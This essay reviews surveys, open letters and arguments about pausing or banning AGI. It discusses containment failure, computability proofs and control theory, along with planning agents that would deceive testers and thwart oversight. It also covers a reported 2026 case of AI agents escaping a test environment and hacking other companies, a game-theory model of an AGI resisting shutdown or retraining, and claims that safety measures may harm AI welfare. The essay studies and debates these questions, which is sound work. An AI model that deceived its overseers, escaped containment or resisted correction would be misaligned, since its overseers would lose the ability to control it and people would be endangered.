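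Other surveys of concern need the same care. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth held both opinions. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports another forecast, in which a panel of 272 specialists from 37 countries, including experts on policy and governance, judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. Among the public, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction in an Ipsos poll covered by The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. That is only about half the share who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, so people evidently have other reasons for wanting a slower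 pace, and jobs are an obvious one.

The wording of forecasting questions also matters. AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that its extinction result is robust because four versions of the question produced similar answers in 2023, but its forecasts of timing are much less stable. Researchers in the latest round gave a 50% chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but put the full automation of every occupation in 2098. Anyone who cites the earlier date to argue for urgent delay should explain why they ignore the later one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may over-represent people optimistic about the field's potential.

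### Three public statements

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training more powerful models for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, but the companies did not pause.

People had very different reasons for not signing the letter, so a missing signature does not necessarily mean that someone opposed delay. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, thought the letter asked for too little and wanted an indefinite pause.

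*Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that 59% of 2,407 paid online respondents supported "the Pause letters". This is poor evidence of support for a pause, because the paper uses that name both for the call to pause and for letters that compared the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to the paper, critics pointed out that some prominent signatories ran AI companies and could have paused their own work.

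In October 2025 the same institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition and was signed by Hinton and Bengio. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* quotes the statement, which would keep the prohibition in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories do not ask anyone to stop work on weaker systems, so a company could comply and still release a new model every month. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time.

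The text sets no threshold for "broad" or "strong" and appoints nobody to decide when either condition has been met. The demand for buy-in gives opinion polls a possible role in policy, whatever one thinks of consent as a moral requirement. Bryson Gillette's results suggest that the public is far from buying in, since only 16% of Americans accepted developing superhuman AI under current conditions. But that could change quickly if a company produced convincing evidence of safety, which 34% said in effect might change their minds.

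Staff of the AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies. They wrote that their employers might be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (text reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories want to be able to slow development but disagree about when to do so, and, as The Decoder noted, they are not calling for a pause.

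A copy of the signatory list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) had 1,134 entries on 28 July, some of them anonymous, and thezvi counted 1,224 a day later. The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

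More than 1,200 signatures show that concern inside the companies extends well beyond a few dissidents. The proportion of staff who agree is unknown, because nobody recorded how many saw the letter and declined to sign. Those who did not sign may have thought it too weak or too strong, or may never have heard of it. Of the 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 stayed anonymous, which suggests that some staff were nervous about signing, and more nervous colleagues may not have signed at all. Pressure could also have added signatures, since signing becomes easier and perhaps even advantageous once an employer endorses a letter.

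Interviews with company insiders have the same weakness. Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, filmed current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic talking about superintelligence. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found them through its own contacts and admits that members of safety teams are over-represented. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks the companies exaggerate the coordination problem and could stop on their own. "Pacing the Frontier" assumes the opposite. A representative survey of company staff, with separate questions about a unilateral and a coordinated pause, would be far more useful than another list of names.

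### Comparing the three

The widest disagreement is between the public and researchers. In the autumn of 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, while only 34% of researchers in the AI Impacts survey preferred a slower pace. The two surveys were almost two years apart and used different questions, so the real gap could be smaller. But the gap is probably real, because the two groups also expect different things from AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, which Portfolio cites, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next twenty years.

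Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do. Those who scored well were more worried about the risks and more likely to support strong regulation, so ignorance of AI does not seem to explain the public's caution. People who called themselves advanced or expert users were more open to unrestricted development, as were people who work in technology. People's views may therefore depend more on whether they work with AI or have a stake in it than on how much they know about it.

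The three groups agree more about placing conditions on AI development than about delaying or banning it. Most of the public supports heavy regulation, nearly all respondents to the small expert survey supported stopping when a model proves too dangerous, and the company staff want the means to slow down if they have to. Strict regulation, with a pause available when something goes wrong, would satisfy many people in all three groups. A permanent ban has much less support. Thirty per cent of Americans said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 17% said the same of AI that matches human experts. Delay is popular with the public in yes-or-no polls, but it is not the dominant preference of researchers, and nobody has measured what AI company staff prefer.

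All of these polls also sampled only Americans. An international pause would have to bind Chinese companies too, and American polls cannot show whether people in China want one.

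## Theoretical arguments that confinement will fail

Even if most people wanted a ban, that would not show that a ban was necessary. The main theoretical reason for stopping development is that confinement will fail once a system is capable enough. Different writers have supplied different parts of this argument, which can be put together as follows:

1. Barriers cannot reliably hold a system that is much more capable than the people who designed them.
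2. Tests cannot show that such a system is safe.
3. Nobody knows how to align such a system, so its developers cannot rely on its goals instead.
4. A failure could be irreversible.
5. Therefore nobody should build such a system yet, or perhaps ever.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) support the premise about irreversibility, warning in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that people could lose control of AI and never regain it. The conclusion also depends on the value judgement that avoiding this danger is worth postponing or giving up the benefits of AI.

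How long a prohibition should last depends on whether the premises describe the limits of today's methods or limits that no method could overcome.

| Premise | If true only of today's methods | If true in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Barriers fail | Delay until barriers improve | Never rely on barriers alone |
| Tests cannot show safety | Delay until tests improve | Permanent ban |
| Alignment is unsolved | Delay until someone solves it | Permanent ban |
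| Failure could be irreversible | Demand strong evidence of safety first | The same |

Weak barriers alone cannot justify a permanent ban, because a well-aligned system would not need containing. How long a ban should last depends most on whether tests can show that a superintelligence is safe. If nobody could ever show this, nobody would know when to lift a pause, even if a laboratory had solved alignment.

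### Why barriers might fail

Nick Bostrom made the best-known case against barriers in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He considered a series of ways to isolate or restrict a superintelligent system and described how it might get around each one. Agar (2016), in *Don’t Worry about Superintelligence*, compares trying to confine such a system to playing a complex strategy game against a far more intelligent player, in which a move that looks excellent to us may have a counter we have not thought of.

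This is a good reason to distrust any particular barrier, but it does not prove that every barrier would fail, because imagining an escape is easier than carrying one out. Developers also cannot simply make the barriers stricter, because heavy confinement makes a system less useful.

Bostrom wanted to delay human-level AI until someone had solved the problem of controlling a superintelligence. Agar thinks Bostrom's reasoning supports going further and abandoning AI altogether. If a superintelligence can outwit any method people devise, having more time to devise them will not help. Bostrom could reply that people should use the time to work on the system's goals rather than its confinement, but Agar says Bostrom doubts that this will work either.

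### The computability proof

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues tried to replace thought experiments with a mathematical proof. They imagine a perfect container in which experts can safely examine the machine, and ask whether the experts could be certain of correctly verifying that it is harmless. Despite the paper's title, the proof is about testing a superintelligence and does not show that one would escape.

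The argument relies on a result from the 1930s. Some computer programs finish, such as one that counts to ten, and others run forever, such as one that keeps counting upwards. The halting problem is to find a procedure that can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no such procedure exists. The usual textbook explanation is that, if there were one, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on itself and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

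Alfonseca and colleagues define a procedure called Harm, which takes a program and its input. For a superintelligence, the input is the state of the world. Harm returns "true" if running the program on that input would harm people, and "false" if it would not. A second procedure, Control, lets the program run only if Harm returns "false". They then prove that Harm cannot exist:

1. Suppose that Harm exists, always finishes, and always gives the right answer.
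2. Take any program T with any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I and then carries out an action that harms people. T runs in isolation and cannot hurt anyone.
3. If T eventually stops, HaltHarm goes on to the harmful action. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets that far and nobody comes to harm.
4. Harm must therefore return "true" for HaltHarm if T stops, and "false" if T runs forever.
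5. Anyone could then use Harm to find out whether any program stops, which Turing and Church proved impossible. Harm therefore cannot exist.

Control depends on Harm, so it cannot exist either. To apply this result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent machine could perform at least one harmful action and could simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Checking the machine would then mean checking every program it might run, including programs like HaltHarm.

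### What the proof leaves open

The mathematics in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* is sound, and its core goes back to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, but it rules out much less than the title suggests. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge point out that a developer needs to check only one particular program, and can design it to be easy to check. They compare this with mathematics, where Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every statement.

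Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has certain properties, works in this way, and engineers have used it to verify an operating system. CSER adds that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, and the second part of the proof would not apply to it. People could in principle carry out any program with pencil and paper, but they do not choose programs at random, and a useful AI would not either.

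Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. A machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty needs information about the whole world, so its developers cannot restrict it in the same way. This is a serious practical objection, and CSER agrees that complex programs may have unforeseen consequences, but the objection is based on experience with verification rather than on the theorem.

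The theorem also applies only to a checker that is right about every program. A checker that rejected everything would never let a harmful program through. A more useful one might approve the programs it could prove harmless and reject the rest, including many harmless ones. A regulator who cares more about preventing a catastrophe than about losing some good products could accept those mistakes.

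Alfonseca and colleagues accept that an approximate checker is possible, at best with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". They did not make this concession in the preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), which described containment as impossible in principle. In the published abstract, they claimed only that "total containment" is impossible, which is a much weaker claim. A small error rate would be acceptable for most software, but may not be for a system whose first failure could be irreversible. The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise of irreversibility, which the proof does not support.

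Taken literally, the theorem would also count against ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app will not start a chain of events ending in nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day without a problem. They doubt that such practical confidence would be justified for superintelligence, because machines that learn are harder to predict. That may well be right, but it is a claim about machine learning rather than computability.

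Their reasoning also makes a ban harder to apply. They say that Rice's theorem makes it impossible to decide in general whether a program is superintelligent, so a regulator could not perfectly identify the programs that a ban on superintelligence covered. Legislators can use imperfect substitutes, such as compute thresholds, but anyone who accepts an imperfect test for applying a ban can hardly reject every container because its safety test is imperfect. The proof is a good reason not to promise complete safety, but it only weakly supports a permanent ban.

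### Yampolskiy's case that AI is uncontrollable

Roman Yampolskiy, who helped write the container papers of 2016 and 2017, makes a more general argument in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He criticizes safety researchers for assuming that the control problem is solvable, when computer scientists normally check whether a problem can be solved before spending resources on it. He focuses on what he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution for that case should also work for easier ones.

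He distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond to a passenger who tells it to stop:

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of the highway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it does not wait for an order, and stops at the gym because it thinks the passenger would benefit from exercise.

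Yampolskiy argues that the passenger in a self-driving car can have control or safety but cannot be guaranteed both. A car that obeys orders literally may cause a crash, and a car that makes every decision itself may be safe but leaves the passenger with no control. The two intermediate kinds of car trade some control for some safety.

He argues against explicit control with a paradox that resembles the halting proof, in which someone orders an AI to disobey. If the AI obeys, it is disobeying, and if it disobeys, it is doing what the order asked. Either way, he says, the AI is not under control. But the paradox shows only that no machine can obey every sentence that has the form of an order. A soldier could not carry out that order either, and this does not make armies uncontrollable. Safety depends on whether an AI obeys orders such as "stop" and "switch off", and the paradox has no bearing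 on those.

Yampolskiy's argument against delegated control is more interesting. Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Yampolskiy replies that such people could be so different from us that the AI would be serving somebody else, and might replace or rewire us to match them. This is a real problem for Yudkowsky's proposal. But Yampolskiy also claims that any superintelligent adviser must have values different from ours, since it would otherwise not be very useful. That does not follow, because a doctor can share a patient's wish to get better and still be useful by knowing more about medicine.

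Yampolskiy also collects impossibility results from other fields. In control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other changing systems, Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest fully successful regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Yampolskiy infers that people cannot control a superintelligence because they cannot model it. Ashby also showed that a regulator that works by correcting errors can never be perfect. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating only after the room has become too cold.

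Thermostats nevertheless heat houses well without modelling everything that happens in the room. They work because a small error does no harm and the thermostat can correct it. The argument from control theory is therefore most worrying for AI if a single error could be catastrophic, so it too relies heavily on the premise about irreversibility.

Yampolskiy's conclusion is stronger than his proofs support. The proofs are meant to show that nobody can have complete control and complete safety with 100% certainty. He concedes that a compromise between capability and control could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk. But he also calls a disaster from misaligned AI "almost guaranteed" without an effective safety programme, and says that partial safety does not exist where human survival is at stake. His proofs are consistent with a risk of one in a million or one in two, and people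 who disagree about bans disagree mainly about the size of that risk.

He also quotes an argument that illustrates his and Sotala's 2014 condition that a policy must cover nearly every AGI. Even if one developer proved its own AI safe, somebody else might independently build an unsafe one and release it widely.

### Agents that nobody can test safely

The most persuasive argument about tests concerns a narrower class of systems, long-term planning agents, which choose actions for their effects far into the future. Some developers create such agents by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act in whatever way earns the most reward. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent would have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control if it got the opportunity.

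Such an incentive makes testing difficult. Suppose an agent would take control from its overseers if it could succeed, and can usually tell whether it could. A test that gives the agent no chance of success is safe, but the testers will learn little because the agent will behave well. They will learn more if they give it a real chance, but they may lose control. Cohen and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare for AI systems that nobody can safely test.

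They propose that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. The prohibition as stated has no end date, so it is a ban, but developers could still build AI that does not make long-term plans. This resembles Aguirre's proposal to prohibit autonomous general systems but allow AI tools.

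This argument requires only that some agents can recognise when misbehaviour would benefit them, not that every barrier fails or that every program can be checked. Its main limitation is that it applies only to tests of behaviour. If researchers learned to read an agent's goals reliably from its internal workings, they would have evidence beyond its good behaviour during a test. The argument therefore supports a prohibition until such a method exists better than it supports a permanent one. Regulators would also have to decide when an agent is "sufficiently capable", and they could not simply test its willingness to deceive, since Cohen and colleagues distrust such tests.

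### Whether safe AI can be built

The most direct reply to the whole argument is that developers can solve alignment, which would make barriers and tests matter much less. Yampolskiy collected the views of several people who thought so. Baumann, among the most confident, put the chance of success at about 90%, or 80% after allowing for the opinions of people who disagreed. He reasoned that developers can design an AI's goals and internal structure as they please, that only one of many possible approaches has to work, and that companies will spend heavily on the problem once it becomes serious.

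Stuart Russell, one of Cohen's co-authors, also expected commercial pressure to help. He wrote that if a household robot cooked the family cat for dinner because it did not understand the cat's sentimental value, the domestic robot industry would be out of business. He thought that solving the safety problem well enough to move forward was "feasible but not easy". This is compatible with his later support for banning some agents, since he could consider the problem solvable but not yet solved.

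Yudkowsky made the same distinction more sharply, saying he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances if people had 200 years to work on the problem and no penalty for failing. He expected neither condition to hold, so his optimism about what is possible in principle is an argument for delay. Another writer whom Yampolskiy quotes put humanity's chance of solving alignment within 20 years at about 1%, as a snap judgement.

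These estimates date from 2020 or earlier, before today's AI systems, and are not derived from data. They still help to separate two policies. Someone who thinks alignment is difficult has reason to want a delay, while a permanent ban makes sense only for someone who thinks alignment is impossible or that nobody could ever confirm success. Baumann's cautious figure is an argument against despair more than for proceeding at full speed, because it still leaves a 20% chance of failure, which would be unacceptable in an aircraft.

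Paul Christiano, another researcher in Yampolskiy's survey, did not consider early failures strong evidence that alignment was impossible. He added that a proof of impossibility would be useful because nobody wants to build an unaligned AI, and the proof would make it easier for people to agree not to build one.

### Agar's reply: early systems will be easy to correct

Nicholas Agar, whom Pittman and Soboleski cited against avoidance, argues that developers are unlikely to produce a system with the goal of wiping out humanity, because they will be able to correct less capable systems along the way. He accepts that people could probably do little to stop a superintelligence that did form this goal. His argument is therefore narrower than the idea that people who can build AGI can manage it.

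Agar divides unsolved technological problems into two kinds. Perhaps nobody in early 2016 knew how to build a car battery with a range of 600 kilometres, but engineers had good reason to expect one because batteries were steadily improving. Nobody knew how to bring back a live Tyrannosaurus from the past either, and no technology was leading in that direction. Agar puts the control of AI in the same group as batteries. He expects the solution to come from progress in AI, so delaying AI research would also delay the solution.

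Agar's reason is that agency, the ability to make plans and act on them, comes in degrees. IBM's computer Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. It could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan a trip there. Agar expects the first autonomous AIs to be similarly clumsy. If a faulty cleaning robot starts ramming people, its makers will notice and can reprogram it. Developers would improve the machines' goals as their abilities grew, much as parents correct a child's behaviour, and other AIs would help to restrain any that went wrong.

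Agar's reply addresses irreversibility and alignment. If developers get many attempts while failures are still small, they do not need to solve alignment before they build anything. Developers detected and responded to failures at AI companies in 2026, which gives his argument some support. But correcting the failures that people notice makes AI safe only if dangerous tendencies appear before the system can hide them. Cohen and colleagues think a sufficiently capable planner would behave well when it expected to fail. In that case, the most dangerous system might give no warning, and developers might think they had corrected a problem that they could no longer detect.

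The analogy with programming is also outdated. Agar expected programmers to "rewrite any offending lines of code", but a modern AI model's behaviour comes largely from billions of learned weights, and no particular line contains its goals. Developers can retrain the model and test the result, but they must again establish whether the test is informative.

His objection to delay is stronger, because researchers probably learn about safety by studying real systems. But it applies only to a delay that stops such study. A pause on training more powerful models could leave researchers free to experiment on existing ones, and would give them more time to do so.

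Agar also disputes the value judgement behind the conclusion. He admits that continuing AI research raises the risk of extinction by a superintelligence from zero to something low, and compares this with a morning jog, which slightly increases the immediate risk of a heart attack but can be justified by the benefits of exercise. The benefits he mentions for AI include better cancer treatment and help with climate change and poverty. The comparison works only if the risk is low, which Agar's opponents deny. An AI company would also be accepting the risk for everyone, whereas a jogger accepts it only for themselves.

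### Resilience instead of prohibition

The other main reply starts from doubt that AI will become so powerful. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a project with his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades. He advises policymakers to "improve resilience, promote diffusion". Resilience is society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, and diffusion is the spread of a technology through the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with non-proliferation, which tries to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

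In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can control AI without perfect alignment. They point to many methods between locking a system in a box and having a person approve everything it does, such as auditing it before use and monitoring it for unusual behaviour. They also doubt that AI will far surpass people at most important tasks. For example, they think that chance limits how accurately anyone can forecast elections, and that trained people are already close to that limit.

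If *AI as Normal Technology* is right, confinement does not face the opponent described in the premise about barriers. But the paper does not refute that premise. According to its closing note, it states a worldview and does not try to answer the literature on superintelligence point by point.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that auditing and monitoring could work indefinitely if AI remained as limited as the two expect. But the group sees no reason why the limit should lie near human ability, because even human forecasting has improved considerably since the 1980s. It expects AI to begin a cycle of self-improvement within two to ten years, in which case control would be useful mainly early on, to buy time for alignment.

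Scepticism about superintelligence is a much stronger argument against some restrictions than against others. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a pause on all advanced AI would do a great deal of harm by holding back useful systems to avoid a danger that was never coming. In that case, a narrowly written ban on superintelligence would prohibit almost nothing that anyone could build, and its main drawback would be the burden of enforcing it.

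Kapoor and Narayanan think enforcement would be very expensive. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call non-proliferation "brittle" because it relies on a single chokepoint. The main techniques for building AI are widely known, and they estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best. Governments would have to keep tightening the rules, and a single discovery that made training much cheaper could make those rules ineffective. Kapoor and Narayanan would prefer to fix weaknesses in the computer systems of hospitals and power grids, and to screen orders for synthetic biological material, because these measures help wherever an attack comes from.

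This objection is to the conclusion rather than to any of the four premises. It could be impossible both to contain an AI and to enforce a ban on it. Resilience might then be the best policy left, but it would not be a safe one. Kapoor and Narayanan argue for resilience mainly as a defence against people who misuse AI. Stronger defences would also hinder an AI acting on its own, at least while it was not much more capable than the defenders. But resilience includes the ability to recover, and people could not recover from an irreversible loss of control.

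Kapoor and Narayanan also set a high bar for what they call extraordinary interventions, which restrict activity before any harm has occurred, burden people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass normal democratic procedures. The more of these features an intervention has, the more justification it needs. A ban on superintelligence would clearly restrict activity before any harm had occurred, but it would not bypass democratic procedures if a legislature passed it in the usual way. Restrictions meant to stop criminals from misusing a company's product burden people who are not directly responsible. That description fits restrictions meant to prevent loss of control badly, because the company that built the system would itself be responsible.

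Their most general objection is that catastrophic misalignment is a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers estimated that it had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements effectively ruled out an impact. They think any such percentage for AI is only a personal judgement, and that governments should not base policy on it.

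The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not consider speculative. It adds that in early 2020 some people dismissed the possibility of a coronavirus pandemic because predicting one required unproven assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has a reliable figure for the risk from AI. But astronomers could take more measurements of the asteroid without making a collision more likely, whereas the most informative experiment with AI may be to build the system. If failure could be irreversible, that is a reason to do as much research as possible beforehand.

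## Ethical arguments about holding AGI back

People who agree on how dangerous AGI would be can still disagree about who may take the risk and whether anyone owes anything to a confined AGI.

### Consent to the risk

A doctor who wants to try a new drug on a patient needs the patient's permission, even if the drug will probably help. A company that builds an AGI it may be unable to control is in effect trying it on everyone without asking them. Aguirre concludes that humanity as a whole should decide deliberately whether to build such systems, rather than leave the decision to a race between companies and countries.

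A requirement of consent, taken literally, would forbid too much. Every aircraft puts people on the ground at some small risk without their consent. If each of eight billion people had a veto, no one could fly, build a dam or open a chemical plant. Societies instead deal with such risks through institutions that set limits on the danger, make those who cause harm pay for it, and let citizens vote for the people who write the rules.

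This reply works much better for aircraft than for AGI. Countries have not agreed on an acceptable risk of losing control, and a company could not compensate anyone after human extinction. Most people at risk also cannot vote in the countries where the leading companies are based. The argument from consent is therefore more convincing as a demand that some legitimate institution authorise the risk than as a demand that every person accept it. That version does not necessarily favour a ban, because a legislature could authorise AGI under strict conditions.

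A ban imposed by a few governments would also affect people who had no say in it. If the United States and China agreed to prohibit AGI and pressured every other country to comply, some people in Brazil or Nigeria, who voted for neither government, might go without treatments that AGI would have discovered. A democratic government answers to voters and courts, while a company answers mainly to its owners. That accountability gives the government a strong claim to forbid AGI development on its own territory, but a much weaker claim to threaten a country that refuses to join.

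Supporters of a ban could reply that a country developing AGI endangers its neighbours, who are entitled to protect themselves. That would justify pressure if the danger were large and the evidence good, but opponents of a ban usually dispute that these conditions are met. A treaty that most countries had joined freely would be easier to defend, because it would rely less on a contested estimate of risk.

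Supporters can also point out that a later government can lift a ban, whereas a loss of control may be permanent. This is a good reason to prefer a ban if wrongly banning AGI and wrongly allowing it are otherwise equally likely and equally bad. But lifting a ban would not help patients who died while it was in force.

Leaving AGI unregulated also raises the problem of consent, because a government that lets its companies take the risk is making a decision for people in other countries. Lack of consent is therefore an objection to both policies, and choosing between them also requires some judgement about how much harm each would do.

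### Must either humans or AGI lose?

Two sides can have conflicting goals without being in a zero-sum contest, because a fight may destroy things that both want. Pittman and Soboleski thought containment researchers wanted a zero-sum outcome between humans and AGI. If the contest were zero-sum, the two could never both gain from cooperating, and people would have to defeat AGI or avoid building it.

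Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, develop this point into a proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They consider an AGI that has different goals from ours and can anticipate how people will react to it. It is also "moderately powerful", meaning it has some chance of escaping human control but can't be sure of winning a fight.

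In their model, each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone. A human attack includes shutting the AGI down, retraining it or controlling it totally, so strict containment counts as an attack. An AGI attacks if it does anything to stop people from pursuing their own goals. Salib and Goldstein choose these illustrative payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AGI alone |
|---|---|---|
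| AGI attacks | 1,000 each | AGI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AGI leaves humans alone | AGI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side attacks, fighting back yields 1,000 instead of 0, and if the other side is peaceful, attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000. Both therefore attack and get 2,000 in total, when they could have had 6,000 by staying peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is not zero-sum because the total depends on what the players do.

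Salib and Goldstein think current law encourages people to attack AGIs. An AGI would be its developer's property, and one that shared 40% of the developer's goals would be worth much less than a replacement that shared 80%, so the developer would want to shut it down or reprogram it. The developer would get most of the benefit, but if the AGI fought back, the rest of humanity would share the danger without being consulted. Threatening the AGI with punishment would not deter it, because it would already expect to lose everything.

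Salib and Goldstein argue that giving an AGI a right not to be shut down or deleted would be too fragile a way to keep the peace if people could still make it work for them. In their model, the AGI would submit only if it got more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. People would need more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. If a successful attack is worth 5,000, the two sides can divide that amount so that both conditions hold. If it is worth only 3,999, there is too little to divide, so the right cannot keep the peace. The AGI would also have reason to doubt that people would respect the right, since they would gain by violating it.

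They propose instead that AGIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can. An AGI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use for its own goals. A contract not to start a war would be worthless, because there might be no court left after a breach, but a court could enforce small trades. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by a surprise attack, so peace is the better choice for both.

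### What the argument for rights requires

The players have to be very patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. That holds only at very low discount rates. If each trade is worth 0.06% less to a player than the one before, even an endless series is worth no more than 5,000. The numbers are only illustrative, but an AGI that expected people to replace it soon would have good reason to value later trades less. The players must also not know which trade will be the last, since a player who knows that trade is about to end has little to lose by attacking.

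Even with these rights, each side must trust the other. Mutual attack remains a stable outcome because neither side wants to be the only peaceful one. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous, because making that sacrifice would signal that people intend to cooperate. They accept that such rights might be hard to withdraw, but think people would unite to override the rights after a serious attack. An AGI that understood this might trust the rights less.

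To trade with an AGI, people would need something to sell it, even if it were better than they were at every task. Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to argue that they would have something. They imagine a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her tax return in half an hour, twice as fast as her accountant. She would lose $500 of work by doing it herself, and the accountant charges only $300, so she hires the accountant. An AGI might likewise pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its chips for something more valuable.

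This works only if people do not use up whatever the AGI is short of. People can live without specialised AI chips but not without energy. Salib and Goldstein admit that an AGI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

The AGI's power must also stay within limits. It could spend its earnings on weapons or on making itself more capable, until it could win a war with few losses and no longer needed to trade. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would combine the rights with duties. An AGI could not improve itself without human oversight or invest in weapons or political influence, and it might have to report how it used its computing power. They would also deny it comprehensive privacy rights and the right to copy itself. These restrictions are a form of containment, and regulators would have to enforce them against a system that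 might be cleverer than they are. The proposal therefore depends partly on containment and cannot simply replace it.

There is some evidence that trade makes peace more likely. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914. Nobody knows how well findings about people apply to AGI, which, unlike people, could copy itself in an afternoon or double its abilities in a year.

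Salib and Goldstein say that a law forbidding dangerous AGI until alignment improves "might be wise, if feasible". They propose giving AIs rights to reduce the danger if AI progress continues, but accept that rights would be useless against a system that could defeat humanity at will. Their argument supports rejecting the idea that either humans or AIs must lose, but is a poor reason to build AGI sooner. Some US states, however, have already moved to ban legal personhood for AI, according to *AI Welfare*, a review of recent research.

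### Whether confinement could wrong the system

Salib and Goldstein's argument depends only on how an AGI behaves. People could wrong an AGI by confining it only if it has welfare, meaning that things can go well or badly for it. If welfare consists of pleasure and pain, the AGI would need to have experiences. If welfare consists of getting what one wants, desires might be enough.

In *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims pointed out that many safety measures would raise serious moral questions if people used them on humans or other animals. Developers restrict what an AI system can do, watch it constantly, deceive it in tests, alter it and shut it down. Long, Sebo and Sims concluded that there is a moderately strong tension between protecting people from AI and protecting AI from people.

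How much each measure would harm an AGI depends on what the system is like. Confinement is terrible for a human prisoner, who needs company and movement, but an AGI might need neither. Confinement would still frustrate an AGI that wanted to act in the outside world.

Altering an AGI's goals is harder to judge. Retraining might leave a system more content, because its new goals would be easier to satisfy. But someone who brainwashes a prisoner into loving the prison has not treated him well, and the same may be true of retraining an AGI that has settled goals of its own. In *AI Welfare Risks*, a summary of his paper on the subject, the philosopher Adrià Moret argues that near-future systems may have welfare and that two current methods, restricting their behaviour and reinforcement learning, could harm them.

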